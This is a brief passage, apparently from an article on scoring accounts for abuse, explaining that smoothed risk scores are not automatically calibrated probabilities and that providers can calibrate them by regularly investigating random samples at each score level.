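All of these thresholds require a calibrated probability, which means that about 34 of every 100 accounts rated 0.34 are guilty. A smoothed score isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. In the example where account X was linked to three offenders whose own scores differed, its smoothed score was also 0.34, but this was only a weighted average. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can rank accounts well and still give biased probabilities.

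A provider can calibrate its scores by investigating random samples of accounts at each level. If only 3% of the sampled accounts with smoothed scores near 0.34 are guilty, it should treat accounts at that level as 3% likely to be guilty and not even ask for identification. It has to repeat the sampling regularly, because offenders who learn to lower their scores will change what each score means.
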